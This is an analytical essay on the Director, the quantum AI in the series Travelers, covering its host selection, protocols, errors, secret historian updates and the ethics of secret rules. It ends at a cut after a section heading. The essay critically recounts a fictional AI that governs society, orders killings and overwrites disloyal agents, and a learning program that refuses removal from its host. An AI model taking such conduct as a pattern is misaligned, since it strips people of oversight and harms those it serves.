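# The Director in the television series Travelers: an AI that secretly rewrites history

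## What is the Director, and how does it act on the past?

*Travelers* is a science fiction television series about people who travel back from a ruined future to prevent it, on the orders of an artificial intelligence they call the Director. Brad Wright, a co-creator of the *Stargate* television franchise, created the series. The Canadian channel Showcase co-produced the first two seasons with Netflix. The series premiered on Showcase on October 17, 2016, and Netflix released it in the rest of the world that December. Netflix alone commissioned the third season, released all ten episodes on December 14, 2018, and cancelled the series in February 2019, after 34 episodes.

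In the series, only a person's mind travels back in time. It enters the body of a twenty-first-century host, who is normally moments from death according to surviving records, and replaces the host's mind. The series calls this an overwrite. The traveler then takes on the host's name, job and family as cover while carrying out missions that the Director assigns, usually without giving reasons.

Thousands of travelers work around the world, and the series follows one team of five. They go by their hosts' names, and people who write about them use those names too.

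| Name | Traveler number | Role | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant MacLaren | 3468 | Leader | A married FBI special agent |
| Marcy Warton | 3569 | Medic | An intellectually disabled woman who cleans a library at night |
| Carly Shannon | 3465 | Tactician | The mother of a baby, with a violent ex-boyfriend in the police |
| Trevor Holden | 0115 | Engineer | A high school athlete |
| Philip Pearson | 3326 | Historian | A college student addicted to heroin |

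Eric McCormack, who plays MacLaren, explained in Den of Geek's *Travelers* that every historian has memorised nearly everything on record about one city in one period. Philip, the team's historian, therefore knows who will win tomorrow's race and who will die tomorrow. The team pays its bills with his knowledge of the races, but knowing about the deaths torments him.

### The world that built it

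Paste's *TV Rewind* says the travelers come from about 430 years in the future. The series rarely shows that world, so viewers have to infer it from what astonishes the travelers in ours: a fresh apple, cow's milk, birds, water that nobody has recycled. The surviving humans live in domes and shelters. Philip remembers the morning in his childhood when Shelter 41 collapsed under the weight of the ice, killing thousands. People there go by numbers, and Philip calls his mother 2144 in a scene noted in Metawitches' blog recap *Travelers Season 1 Episode 5* (2016).

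The collapse had several causes, and the series never makes their order clear. The asteroid Helios 685 is due to strike 18 months after the sixth episode and cause what Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 6* (2016) describes as disruption on an apocalyptic scale. Wars with antimatter weapons also contribute, as does an ice age in which lakes dry up before the glaciers reach southern Canada. Paste's critic, Alexis Gunderson, reads the whole series as a story about climate change. That fits its mood better than its plot, since the event the Director works hardest to prevent in season 1 is the asteroid strike. Before the mission to stop it, the travelers recite a vow "to make the Earth whole, the lost unlost, at peril of our own birth". They mean the last part literally, because if the asteroid misses, their parents may never meet.

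For eleven episodes, viewers know the Director only as the top of the chain of command, which could be a general or a committee. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 11* (2017) correctly guessed that it was a computer, because nobody ever used a pronoun for the Director and no human could get through so much data. In the season 1 finale, Grace Day (Traveler 0027), a programmer from the future, admits to the team that she has just rebooted it. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 12 Grace Recap* (2017) transcribes her explanation that the Director is "a highly advanced quantum AI program and I am the lead programmer". MacLaren and the others have always known what the Director is, but they are aghast that anybody could reset it.

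MacLaren's protest is also the best description of the Director's place in the future. He says the AI has been running "every facet of our lives" since long before he was born. The time travel programme is therefore only part of its work governing a whole society, and the society his team left was loyal to it. Human programmers created the Director, including Grace. Ellis (Traveler 0014), another programmer close to it, wrote code so important that he flees to the past to hide it. The hardware exists because in 2068 Robert Fraser finds, by chance, a meteorite in a dry lake bed. An element in the meteorite makes a room-temperature superconductor possible. The necessary quantum processing, the leap in artificial intelligence, the transfer of consciousness and the Director itself all depend on that superconductor.

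Mind Matters (2019) calls the Director an artificial superintelligence, and most of the travelers talk as if it were all-knowing. Grace is less impressed. In a season 3 line quoted in Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3* (2019), she says that she knows exactly what its capabilities and limitations are, and that it "needs programmers, people to collaborate". She has some pride at stake, but the missions on screen mostly support her claim.

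### From a record to an order

Trevor gives the plainest account of the Director in the eleventh episode, when he tells a school counsellor whose life he is trying to save, "It's a calculation, really." The Director studies the historical record and works out which actions, large or small, would do most to improve the conditions that the travelers left behind. The travelers call this programme of changes the Grand Plan. Each change goes through the same cycle.

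The Director begins by reading, with people's help, whatever traces of our time survived the centuries: news reports, social media profiles, location data and camera footage. According to the recap in MetaFilter's *Travelers* (2016), from a community site where viewers discuss each episode, Grace led the team on social media. In the series, that team is responsible for identifying hosts.

The Director then chooses a host, for which it needs a TELL (the time, elevation, latitude and longitude of a death). Phones and satellite positioning make these figures exact enough, which is why the travelers come to the twenty-first century and no earlier. The counsellor asks Trevor why nobody went back to stop the Second World War; the reason is that nobody then was recording deaths to the second and the metre. Among people with a usable TELL, the Director prefers the young and the well placed. Wright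 told TV Show Patrol that MacLaren's host, an FBI agent, was "perfectly placed to be very, very helpful", and McCormack added that the travelers otherwise have to take what they can get. The five hosts of the first episode had nothing in common except that they died in the same city on the same day.

Critics at Large's *Unexpected Destinations* (2016), a review written after only three episodes, suspected that the rule requiring a dying host was a moral scruple and that the machinery would work on anybody. Later episodes bear this out. The sender needs a position, and by season 2 Philip can supply one from the field. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 8* (2018) describes him watching a lakeside cabin and using new software to establish TELLs for two living guards. Because a TELL specifies a point in space rather than a person, a transfer can reach the wrong host. This happened in the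 first test, in 2001, when the Director aimed Traveler 001 at a man in the World Trade Center, but the man left the room and 001 woke up in somebody else.

The series attributes the transfer to quantum entanglement without explaining the physics further. Grace says the alignment demands "unforgiving precision". A misfire kills the incoming mind, and Trevor, an early test subject, recalls that more than 30 percent of transfers once misfired. Misfires still happen. In the fifth episode, a family of four is about to die in a car crash. Travelers arrive in the mother, the father and the son, but the daughter, Charlotte, stays herself because the team's historian was lost on the way.

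A newly arrived traveler has between a few seconds and several minutes to avoid the host's recorded death, and an on-screen clock counts down the time for the viewer. In the first episode, Philip drops the syringe that would have killed his host, Trevor concedes the fight, and Carly stares down the man who was about to beat her to death. Metawitches' *Travelers* (2016) describes how Trevor catches MacLaren at the edge of an elevator shaft, so MacLaren is standing there unhurt when the fifth traveler overwrites him, and the transfer ends his mind rather than the accident. Travelers do not always survive their arrival. In the second episode, one who was meant to receive stolen antimatter cannot prevent his host's suicide, and the team has to improvise.

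Once travelers are in place, the Director usually gives them orders through a messenger, a child whom it controls for a few seconds, long enough to walk up to a traveler and recite the order. The messenger must be below the age of puberty because being controlled this way generally kills adults. Marcy goes over this reason in the third episode, and Trevor agrees but says he still finds the children creepy. Two adults die after the Director uses them as messengers. Ellis drops dead after speaking one order, to destroy a machine in his barn, and the wife of Traveler 001 dies when the Director tries to reach her husband through her.

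The Director also sends occasional text messages, and a newly arrived traveler can carry instructions in his head. In season 3 it speaks through Ilsa, a powerful AI that a contemporary engineer has built. An ordinary messenger program only delivers a sentence, according to the fan-written Travelers Wiki, but the Director designs one that can learn and solve problems, and puts it into a twelve-year-old girl named Naomi. On a school visit to a nuclear power plant, she leaves her class, walks into the control room and types until she has averted an accident. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 5* (2018) describes her as moving as if in a trance. Afterwards the program refuses to leave her. The Director has evidently misjudged its own tool, because the program has kept learning past the point that the Director intended. It jumps into Trevor before the Director finally removes it.

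The Director can have injured travelers treated with nanites, microscopic machines that repair tissue from the inside. A special medical team uses them on MacLaren after he survives an airliner crash. Nanites are scarce, and most travelers never see any. When Marcy is dying in season 1, she and another medic agree that they can do nothing unless the Director authorises help from the better-equipped doctors. In season 2, one of those doctors gives Marcy a few nanites for a sick colleague. According to the episode discussion in MetaFilter's *Travelers*, she holds them back in case the patient's organs fail. The nanites don't work against the epidemic in that episode.

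In the last step, a mission alters events, and centuries later the Director reads the traces those events left. Many of these traces require no effort from the travelers, since death notices and traffic cameras record the effects of their work anyway. The travelers also store data deliberately in archives, which are sealed vaults in several cities, including Seattle and Shanghai, whose vault appears in Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 9* (2019). The vaults hold blood samples. MetaFilter's *Travelers* explains in its account of the episode "Archive" that nanites in the blood carry information encoded in DNA, which a future Director can read.

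As a result, travelers' knowledge goes out of date, because they remember a history that has since been changed. MacLaren's whole team recalls the fall of Shelter 41, but Ellis, who left later, tells them that its inhabitants are alive and have started the Faction, a movement against the Director. By the eighth episode, the sporting results Philip remembers have started to be slightly wrong, and historians need periodic updates. It is never quite clear whether the Director remembers the histories it has erased. Metawitches offers a viewer's speculation that it can see alternative timelines directly, because no digital archive would survive an ice age in the detail that the Director seems to have. On screen, though, the Director mostly behaves as if it relies on records, and its failures come from that reliance.

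### Where the method breaks down

A traveler can arrive no earlier than the most recent arrival, a limit Trevor attributes to "ripples in space-time" and sums up as "no do-overs". Each transfer therefore puts all earlier moments out of reach, for every host, so the Director can never go back and prevent an early mistake. It can only send something to a later point to repair the damage.

The Director makes mistakes because people lie about themselves. Wright has said in several interviews that the series began with this idea. In The Televixen's *Travelers Creator and Showrunner Brad Wright Talks Casting and Storytelling*, he describes what we post as "a permanent record in history going forward for hundreds of years", including the parts that are not true. Marcy was the first character to come from this idea. She and her social worker, David Mailer, had made up an online profile for her as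 an exercise in social skills. Centuries later, somebody believed the profile and chose her as the host for the team's doctor.

The medic who arrived in Marcy's body had a damaged brain, which gave her seizures and would have killed her. Grace blames herself for the oversight. The rule about arrivals prevents Grace from picking a different host, so months later she loads a copy of the medic's original transfer into the healthy part of the same brain. The copy knows nothing of the months in between and has never met David, whom the earlier version had fallen in love with.

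Season 2 adds a twist to the error. Marcy had told MacLaren that her host's brain was underdeveloped from birth, but the season reveals that Traveler 001, while in hiding, injured the original Marcy by testing a transfer machine on her. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 10* (2018) criticizes this as a drastic rewriting of her origin, which is partly fair. The change still fits the theme, since a man careful to leave no trace would have left no record of the injury for Grace's researchers to find.

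The Director knew when and where Philip's host would overdose, but Philip landed in a body that was already dependent on heroin. He is the team's historian, whose job depends on his memory, and he spends the first season fighting withdrawal. Wright told TV Show Patrol that he imagined Philip's reaction as "Thanks, Director." In season 3, a mathematician, Traveler 7189, is sent into a host who was a serial killer, which nobody had ever found out. The police arrest him within moments of his arrival, though humanity's survival depends on his mission. The Director's errors also involve people who aren't hosts. In the histories that the travelers learned, the physicist Dr. Delaney helped the army turn antimatter into a weapon, but when they meet her, she is against it.

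The Director cannot see what happens where nothing makes a record. Trevor uses this to try to save the school counsellor, the original Grace Day. He knows from Philip's list that she is about to die and become a host, and that traffic cameras cover the spot. He sedates her and takes her deep into a forest, away from any device, and the time of her death passes without her being overwritten. Then she escapes, reaches her car and telephones for help. The call gives away her position, and a traveler overwrites her at the wheel. That traveler is the programmer Grace, who is later revealed to have picked the host without the Director's permission. She used the same machinery as the Director, however, so she also needed a record of the host's location.

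Traveler 001 also survives by staying away from cameras for years, as Farnor (2018) recounts in *Netflix UK TV review*. In season 3, the team switches off the lights and cameras around Trevor so that the Director cannot overwrite him while they treat his illness. But travelers also lose the Director's help when it cannot find them. Ellis surrounds his farm with a field that blocks signals, and when the team comes under threat there, Grace tells him to turn it off so that the Director can locate and help them.

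### "17 Minutes"

The seventh episode of season 2 illustrates all these limits. The team drives to a remote mountain lake to collect a meteorite as it lands, which Fraser will need to find in 2068. The Faction is likely to want it too. Before the team can launch its boat, divers with machine guns surface and kill all five members.

The Director responds with Protocol Alpha, an emergency order that suspends the other rules until a critical mission is done. It has about 17 minutes to act, and Microsoft's *Ave Machina* lists only two possible hosts within range. They are Carrie and her brother Wayne, skydivers about to collide in mid-air. MetaFilter's *Travelers* (2017) recaps the attempts by traveler number.

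| Traveler | Host | What the traveler does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5001 | Carrie | Avoids the collision, calls MacLaren and the FBI, takes the car of her friend Lars | A guard on the road shoots her; she reaches the lake moments too late |
| 5002 | Carrie | Collides with Wayne, who falls to his death; runs to a parked pickup | A dog in the pickup attacks her |
| 5003 | Carrie | Opens Wayne's parachute for him, lures the dog out with a sandwich, stabs the guard | Reaches the lake shouting, but the team reacts too slowly |
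| 5004 | Carrie | Lands and staggers towards the car | Collapses |
| 5005 | Carrie | Cannot stand; begs Lars to go in her place | Lars has no idea what she means; she dies |
| 5006 | Carrie | Nothing | Dies before she can open her parachute |
| 5007 | Carrie | Not shown | A screen registers a failure |
| 5008 | Wayne | Drives Lars's car to the pickup, takes the motorcycle from the back of it, then runs | The guard shoots him before he can warn the team |
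| 5009 | A truck driver | Kills the guard and joins the fight while 5008 shouts the warning | The team lives and recovers the meteorite |

Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 7* (2018) counts six attempts in Carrie instead of seven. But it also gives Wayne and the truck driver the numbers 5008 and 5009, so seven must be right. The traveler it leaves out is presumably 5007, whom the audience never sees. The recaps also disagree about whether the guard hits Carrie in the leg or the neck, but that detail doesn't matter here.

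The Director knows little at the start. It does not foresee the ambush, and it does not know about the guard or the dog, or that the FBI's nearest armed support is at least 25 minutes away. A lake in the mountains produces hardly any records, so the Director has to create some by sending people to fail there. Traveler 5003 knows that there is a knife in the pickup because the previous attempt left footage on a sports camera, which either the Director or somebody else in the future watched. One of Metawitches' readers asked how the Director could be learning from each attempt, and it seems to learn simply from records like this footage.

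Because the Director cannot rerun the morning at will, each attempt gives it more information but leaves it in a worse position. Under the rule about arrivals, 5002 has to enter Carrie slightly later than 5001 did, which is too late to avoid the collision. Carrie's body also weakens as she is overwritten again and again in mid-air, and 5005 tells Lars that the strain has been too much. From the fourth attempt on, these disadvantages outweigh what the Director has learned.

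Metawitches objects that the Director should have switched to Wayne much sooner. The objection is stronger than it looks, because the wasted transfers used up Carrie and also delayed the earliest moment at which anyone could arrive in Wayne. Perhaps the Director can only discover that a host is no longer usable by losing a traveler in her, but no character offers that excuse.

Viewers on MetaFilter also asked how the Director could send 5002 if the team dies and the meteorite is lost, since there should then be no Director. One commenter proposed that changes take time to ripple forward, which leaves the Director a little while to act. Another thought that the mission was only a precaution, and that the attackers could not have found the meteorite without the team's coordinates. Both explanations are guesses, since the episode does not address the problem. One viewer considered it a huge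 plot hole.

The logging truck saves the team. Its driver was not a candidate at first, because in the original history he did not die that day. He becomes one during the first version of 5008's run, when he blocks the road and the guard pursuing Wayne loses patience and shoots him. This gives the Director a death near the lake at a known time. Just before this attempt, the episode cuts back to a gas station that morning, and Metawitches takes this to mean that the loop restarts from there. MetaFilter's version fits the rules better. A screen shows 5008's mission still active while 5009's begins, so the driver's traveler arrives after Wayne's, as the rules require. The episode doesn't show whether the Director meant to provoke the shooting or merely made use of it.

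MacLaren and his team remember none of the earlier versions. As far as they know, the morning happened once, and the Director had already sent help when the divers came out of the lake.

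## What do the protocols demand, and what do they hide?

Every traveler must follow six numbered rules, called protocols. The team refers to them by number, and MacLaren tends to end a mission by announcing "Protocol 5" and going home. A seventh rule, Protocol 2H, applies only to historians, who must keep it secret from everyone else. The table uses the wording in Metawitches' *Travelers Seasons 1-3* (2021). Other versions differ slightly, and some add "do not interfere" to Protocol 3.

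| Protocol | Wording | Protects the timeline? | Keeps travelers ignorant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mission comes first. | Indirectly | No |
| 2 | Leave the future in the past. Don't jeopardize your cover. | Yes | Yes |
| 2H | Historian updates are not to be discussed with anyone. Ever. | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Don't take a life. Don't save a life. Unless otherwise directed. | Yes | No |
| 4 | Do not reproduce. | Yes | No |
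| 5 | In the absence of direction, resume your host's life. | Yes | No |
| 6 | Traveler teams should stay apart unless instructed otherwise. | Indirectly | Yes |

Protocol 1 puts the mission above everything, including a traveler's life. In the season 2 episode "11:27", the Director orders Trevor to carry a bomb into a company that is developing a dangerously invasive plant. Philip disarms the bomb remotely to save him. According to MetaFilter, Philip argues afterwards that the mission was not worth Trevor's death, that other companies have similar prototypes, and that the team could find a safer way to destroy this one. His teammates, including Trevor, are angry, but they have no answer when he points out that all of them have gone off mission before. Somebody else later completes the mission and Trevor lives, which partly supports Philip's argument.

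### Rules that protect the timeline

The Director plans from records, and those records become less reliable whenever a traveler changes something on his own initiative. Protocol 3 rules out the biggest of these changes, since a person who lives or dies unexpectedly alters everything that follows from that life. The protocol also protects the supply of hosts, because the Director finds most of them through recorded deaths. Philip, who has memorised hundreds of those deaths, breaks the rule in the third episode. He sends anonymous tips to the FBI to prevent killings and then, according to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 3* (2018), invents a mission to rescue a kidnapped boy named Aleksander.

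The words "unless otherwise directed" let the Director decide when travelers may kill or save someone. In season 1 it orders MacLaren to keep a congressman named Bishop alive through a plane crash that kills nearly everyone else on board. In season 2 it orders the team to assassinate Bishop because he will be more useful as a martyr.

Protocol 4 forbids travelers to reproduce, because a child who was never in the original history could have thousands of descendants by the Director's time. MacLaren breaks this rule when Kat, his host's wife, becomes pregnant. The pregnancy goes wrong, and the Director sends Hall, the leader of another team, to the hospital to inject a drug from the future into Kat's drip. The drug dissolves a clot that would have killed her, but the baby dies. Hall tells MacLaren that Kat was not supposed to die, so the breach had also endangered someone who survived in the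 original history.

Protocol 5 sends travelers back to their hosts' jobs and families between missions, mostly for cover. The host died in the original record, so there is no later life to preserve, although a familiar routine limits the new effects a traveler has. Philip largely ignores the rule. He lives in the team's garage and has little to do with the people his host knew. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 9* (2018) reasonably asks why Marcy has to keep up her host's life when nobody expects it of Philip.

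Trevor stretches the same rule in the other direction. A football coach abused Trevor's host and the host's friend Kyle, and Trevor argues that exposing the man is part of the life he took over. Philip knows that the coach will get caught anyway, but not for a long time. He warns Trevor against another vigilante mission, then helps him with it.

### Rules that keep travelers in the dark

Protocol 2 is useful because people who hear about the future will act differently, and a traveler who exposes the programme could end it. In the season 2 finale, Traveler 001 kidnaps people close to the team and forces its members to reveal on video that they are travelers. According to MetaFilter, MacLaren tells Kat in his recording that he is Traveler 3468.

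But Protocol 2 also forbids travelers to discuss the future with each other, according to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices. The need for cover does not explain this part. Travelers leave the future at different dates and remember different histories, so a newcomer can tell a team what its work has achieved. Ellis breaks the rule when he tells MacLaren's team what became of Shelter 41. The team would not otherwise have known that the plan had saved thousands of people, or that many of them were now fighting it.

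Protocol 6 limits the damage that one captured or careless traveler can do, and real spy networks separate their agents for the same reason. Protocol 6 also leaves each team knowing very little about the others. In the fourth episode, the Director sends MacLaren's team to help Hall's, which has just been in a shootout with Russian travelers who had decided to keep both the money and the component they were selling. The Travelers Wiki describes MacLaren's shock at learning that traveler teams turn on each other, and one of Hall's men scoffs that MacLaren must be new.

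Three more protocols cover special situations. Protocol Alpha, the emergency order in "17 Minutes", suspends the other rules for one critical mission. Protocol Epsilon applies to threats to the archives. In season 3 the Faction plants nuclear bombs in them, and Metawitches describes a team in Shanghai drilling through the roof of a vault and lowering a tool on a cable towards the bomb. Protocol Omega, which the Director invokes at the end of the series, lifts all the rules permanently because the Director will no longer intervene. It can mean that the future is safe or that nothing can save it, and the travelers can't tell which from the order.

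Alpha and Omega release travelers from rules, so travelers can hardly break them. Epsilon is easier to break, but the attacks on the archives mainly make the other rules harder to follow. For example, a traveler on a solo mission enlists David, Marcy's former social worker, to help him get a wounded archivist to the vault.

### The trial in "Donner"

The first season's eighth episode shows how the travelers punish one of their own. Four travelers are due to arrive together. Three will enter women who work for a webcam company, and the fourth, Traveler 4022, will enter Aaron Donner, who has come to bomb their building. Traveler 4022 is supposed to defuse the bomb, but he fails, and the explosion kills the other three just after they arrive.

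TV Tropes' *Travelers S 1 E 08 Donner* describes what follows. Donner hits MacLaren, who has come to help him, with a pipe wrench. After his arrest, he pretends to be the original bomber. At a hearing with the district attorney, he offers to reveal the travelers' secret in return for witness protection and a peaceful life. He tells everything before he discovers that everyone in the room is a traveler, and the hearing becomes his trial for treason. He confesses that he couldn't defuse the bomb, the court finds him guilty, and another traveler immediately overwrites him.

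TV, eh?'s *A horrible sacrifice is made on Travelers* (2016) instead describes Donner's brain as fried on arrival and the overwriting as what happens when a transfer doesn't stick. The episode contradicts this, because Donner remembers his team and his task, and he aims the wrench precisely at MacLaren's implanted communicator.

The trap works because Protocol 6 keeps Donner from knowing which officials are travelers, so he confesses to the people he is betraying. TV Tropes notes that the travelers were safe either way. If the transfer had failed, a delusional bomber would have embarrassed himself, and if it had succeeded, his peers were there to judge him. Those peers were not impartial, because his plan would have exposed all of them.

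Overwriting is a convenient punishment for a secret organisation because it kills the offender's mind without leaving a dead body to explain, and it provides a host for somebody else. The new arrival, Traveler 4024, has done nothing wrong but has to serve Donner's prison sentence. He brings word that the future is getting worse despite the travelers' work. Luca, a member of Hall's team who was arrested in the fourth episode, then approaches him in prison and implies that he will lose faith in the Director over time. TV Tropes counts this as a breach of Protocol 2, but Protocol 6 covers contact between separate teams. The Director would have reason to prevent such conversations, since Luca later joins the Faction.

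In season 2, the Director stages a trial of Grace to find out which of the three judges is disloyal. The judges, all senior travelers, arrive to try her for taking a host without permission and undermining the Grand Plan. Like Donner, they don't know the real purpose of their assignment. The Director has the disloyal judge overwritten.

Most offenders are treated far more leniently. Philip, Trevor and MacLaren break several protocols between them and survive. Metawitches believes that MacLaren is the Director's favourite and that it saved Kat to keep him happy, but this is a viewer's speculation and doesn't explain why the others escape punishment. A better explanation is that the Director tolerates disobedience from travelers who remain loyal and kills those who turn against the programme. In the season 2 finale, the team members confess on video to save hostages, fearing that the Director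 may overwrite them for it. The Director lets them live, which also fits this explanation.

### What Philip cannot tell his team

Protocol 2H requires Philip to deceive the other four members of MacLaren's team, though all five trust each other with their lives. He learns of the rule in the season 2 episode "Update", when the Director summons him to his first historical update. Metawitches finds it odd that Philip, a historian, had never heard of these updates.

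The update takes place in a mostly empty cinema, where each historian has a seat marked with a traveler number. A woman near Philip, there for the second time, points out a man on his third visit, whose face is full of dread. An archivist, Traveler A-26, explains that they are about to receive the history relevant to their team's role in the Grand Plan, including host candidates and investments. They may also learn what will happen to their teammates, the people they love and themselves. The archivists withhold only the date of each historian's own death. A-26 tells them never to discuss the update with anyone and calls the knowledge a burden they will carry until they die. Baroque music plays while coloured code flashes on the screen, and by the end Philip is crying openly.

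The historians also receive two kinds of pills. The green ones correct chemical imbalances in the brain straight after the update. The yellow ones are for what the archivist calls projections, which are visions of other timelines and an unavoidable side effect of acquiring memories this way. Before the episode ends, Philip sees his teammates across the room consoling MacLaren, and they fade as he walks towards them. He quickly takes some of the yellow pills. Metawitches wonders whether they are addictive, which is a serious question because Philip is recovering from heroin addiction. He can't tell Marcy, the team's medic, what the pills are for without breaking Protocol 2H. He throws the pills out in season 3.

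He starts lying to his friends almost at once. The team needs money, so he gives Carly a winning lottery ticket worth $86,000 and tells Marcy which numbers to play for another $62,000. He says that a messenger came with very detailed instructions, but there was no messenger. Metawitches calls this not exactly a lie, since the Director did provide the information.

Philip's silence about Kyle is harder to forgive. Trevor spends much of the episode trying to persuade Kyle to report the coach with him. Kyle can't face it. He gets drunk and stops his car at a junction, apparently waiting to drive into traffic, and a traveler overwrites him there. When Trevor breaks the news, Philip already knows, because Kyle was a host candidate. Philip has nobody to confide in, and only imagines confessing everything to his addiction support group. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2* suggests that travelers are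 better off in relationships with each other because they can be honest, but makes an exception for historians, who can be honest only with other historians.

Even historians offer one another little comfort. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 6* (2018) describes an update at which one of them dies, a new traveler takes over his body, and the rest carry on as if nothing had happened. The Faction then breaks in and kidnaps the historians. Traveler 5532, a historian who now occupies Kyle's body, sympathises with the Faction and gives it information that it uses to save somebody's life, which is the clearest breach of Protocol 2H in the series.

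### Can secrecy make an act right?

Trevor gave the best argument for Protocol 2H when he kidnapped his school counsellor because her name was on Philip's list. If travelers could ask their historian about anyone they cared for, many would do the same, and the Director's calculations would soon be worthless.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave a general version of this argument in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. Sidgwick was a utilitarian and judged acts by how much happiness they produce for everyone. Utilitarians have good reason to support ordinary rules, such as the rule against lying, because people generally do better when everybody keeps them. But a careful person could sometimes do more good by breaking one. If other people found out, they might copy the exception in the wrong cases or stop trusting the rule, and the harm could outweigh the good. Sidgwick concluded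 that an act can be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, and that this opinion should itself stay comparatively secret.

Most of the protocols are easy to defend by this standard. Protocols 3, 4 and 5 keep travelers from disturbing the timeline. Protocols 2 and 6 require cover, which is justified because the programme could not survive if the public knew about it. Protocol 2H closely resembles Sidgwick's final step, because the rule of secrecy is itself secret.

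Sidgwick's argument holds only if whoever makes the exception judges well and the secret is likely to stay hidden. But the Director makes serious mistakes, and the Faction finds the historians. Sidgwick also thought that these puzzles would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians. The travelers are closer to such a community than most people are, since they share the Director's goal and accept that success may mean they were never born. The argument therefore supports keeping secrets from people in the twenty-first century better than it supports keeping them from travelers. Trevor and Philip weaken this point, because they share the goal but still give in when they know the person who is going to die.

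Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, attacked Sidgwick's position in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) as "Government House utilitarianism", a name taken from the official residences of British colonial governors. Under it, a small elite knows the real reasons for the rules and everybody else just follows them. Williams thought that a society's ethical practices should not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. He also doubted that one person could combine the elite's point of view with the followers'. Being a loyal friend means caring about the friend, which is hard to do while regarding loyalty as merely a useful device.

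Williams's objection, though not written about secret agents, applies to some protocols much more than others. Travelers know about Protocols 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and could keep following them after hearing the full reasons. An agent can agree in advance that nobody will tell her who the other agents are. Protocol 2 is acceptable between travelers as a rule about cover, but much less so when it stops them finding out whether the plan is working. Protocol Omega has a similar fault, because it releases travelers from their duties without telling them whether they succeeded. Protocol 2H is the clearest failure, because it works only as long as the rest of the team doesn't know about it. Philip also illustrates Williams's second worry, since he has to be Trevor's friend while keeping a list with Kyle's name on it.

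Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They imagine a surgeon who could let a patient die during a delicate operation, with no risk of discovery, and use the organs to save four other people. They accept that the surgeon would be right to do it if the consequences really are better overall, and that nobody should advocate this publicly, because patients need to trust their surgeons. Most people find this appalling, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer do not think their reaction refutes the argument. They argue that strong feelings against such acts are useful, so we should expect to have them even in the rare case where the act is right.

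Defenders of secret morality judge a protocol by its effects. They would probably accept Protocols 1 to 6, except for Protocol 2's ban on comparing histories, which can hide useful information about the plan's failures. Protocol 2H is harder to judge because it hides both what an update contains and the fact that updates happen at all. There is a good case for hiding the contents, as Trevor's kidnapping of the counsellor shows. The case for hiding that updates happen is much weaker, since the team already knows that Philip has memorised people's deaths. If his teammates knew about the updates and agreed not to ask what was in them, Marcy could keep an eye on the pills and Philip would not need to invent messengers. This would keep most of the benefit of secrecy and do less harm, so even defenders of secret morality should prefer it.

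The Director might have a reason, never mentioned on screen, for the stricter rule. But only the Director has the records needed to judge whether the rule does more good than harm, so the travelers have to trust its judgment.

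## Why do the travelers obey orders they cannot check?

The Director governed the travelers' society long before most of them were born, and they volunteered for its programme. In an argument that Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 1* transcribes, Carly reminds Marcy that she trained for years in medicine and combat and was chosen over hundreds of other volunteers. The people who reach the twenty-first century are therefore unusually loyal. Anyone who doubted the Grand Plan was unlikely to apply, and the Director, which chooses who goes, had little reason to send doubters.

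Many travelers also distrust the alternative, letting people decide. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Analysis and Speculation* quotes Grace: "Humans make decisions based on greed, desire, hate. It's been proven." She and the others grew up among the results of human wars, and they value unity. In the sixth episode, a senior engineer named Bloom arrives with bad news, including that the future is less united than it used to be. Metawitches replies to Grace that people also act out of generosity and love. Another weakness in Grace's argument is that people like her programmed the Director and picked many of its hosts, so human failings could have affected its decisions too.

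Travelers also trust the Director because it seems to foresee events. Early in season 3 it needs to convince Joanne Yates, an FBI agent who has never heard of it, so it has a scientist text her a message she doesn't understand. The next day she reads that a bird strike forced a jet to crash-land and that the pilot saved 34 people, and she realises that the text predicted it. Travelers see similar proof whenever Philip picks a winning horse. But a correct prediction only shows that the Director has good records. To choose a mission well, it also has to know what would happen if somebody acted differently, which it cannot learn from a newspaper archive.

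Fear only partly explains why the travelers obey. They know that the Director can overwrite them, as it did Donner, but MacLaren's team keeps breaking rules and surviving. Jenny, a traveler who helps Philip with his addiction, often says that the Director would stop them if it objected. That reasoning would excuse anything a traveler gets away with, and Jenny turns out to belong to the Faction.

Finally, travelers have nothing else to follow. They can't go home, and until the Faction appears, nobody offers them another way to save the future. In the season 2 episode "11:27", the traveler who lives as Congressman Bishop learns that his new mission is to let Carly shoot him. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 4* (2017) describes him complaining about his wasted life and wishing he had never volunteered, but he still gives his speech on schedule.

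### MacLaren, Philip and Carly

MacLaren is the team's believer in the Director. At the end of "11:27", after disarming the bomb that would have killed Trevor, Philip suggests other ways to stop the dangerous seed, such as wiping the company's files. Without criticizing these ideas, MacLaren replies that the team will carry them out if the Director orders it, and that until then the matter is out of their hands.

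Philip thinks the Director is useful but fallible. In season 3, Traveler 5069 arrives and lectures him about loyalty while deleting the team's confession videos. Then 5069 starts hallucinating a friend from the future, because his host has schizophrenia. When he asks why the Director would choose such a body for him, Philip, who woke up addicted to heroin, tells him, "It makes mistakes, just like us."

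This scene suggests that the travelers with the worst hosts may doubt the most, since a comfortable life makes it easier to believe in a plan. MacLaren took over a life with a good salary, a big house and a wife he comes to love. Carly's host had a violent ex-boyfriend, and Carly loses a job because he files assault charges against her. She also loses custody of her host's son. Metawitches points out that MacLaren could have helped her with a few phone calls to the ex-boyfriend's superiors in the police, but didn't.

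The theory fits Philip and 5069, and it fits Bishop, whose host had a bad heart. It fits Carly less well. She resents MacLaren much more than she resents the Director, and by season 3 she is defending the mission. When MacLaren says they all need to get back to their Protocol 5, meaning their hosts' lives, she answers, "Oh, now you care about the mission." Philip's host is not his only reason for doubt, because he also knows the names of people the Director lets die. Trevor has lived longer than the others and is the most loyal. When he develops a brain disorder in season 3, he agrees on a time for the Director to overwrite him, and he is angry when his friends cure him instead.

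MacLaren's comfortable life also gives him a reason to disobey. Before the first season ends, he himself breaks a direct order for the sake of his host's wife.

### The flight in "Bishop"

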